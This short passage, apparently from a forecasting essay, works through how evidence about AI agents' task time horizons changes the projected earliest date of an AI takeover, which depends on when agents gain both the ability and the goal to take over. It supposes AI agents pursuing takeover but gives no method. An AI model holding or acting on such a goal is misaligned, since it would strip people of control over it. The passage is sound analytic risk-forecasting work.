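Suppose a forecaster expected agents to have the ability to take over in 2040 and the goal of doing so in 2035. If evidence from task time horizons moves the date for the ability to 2028, the earliest date for a takeover moves only from 2040 to 2035, because agents would not have the goal until then. If the forecaster had expected the goal in 2045, the takeover date would not move. It would move by the full 12 years only if the forecaster expected agents to have the goal by 2028.
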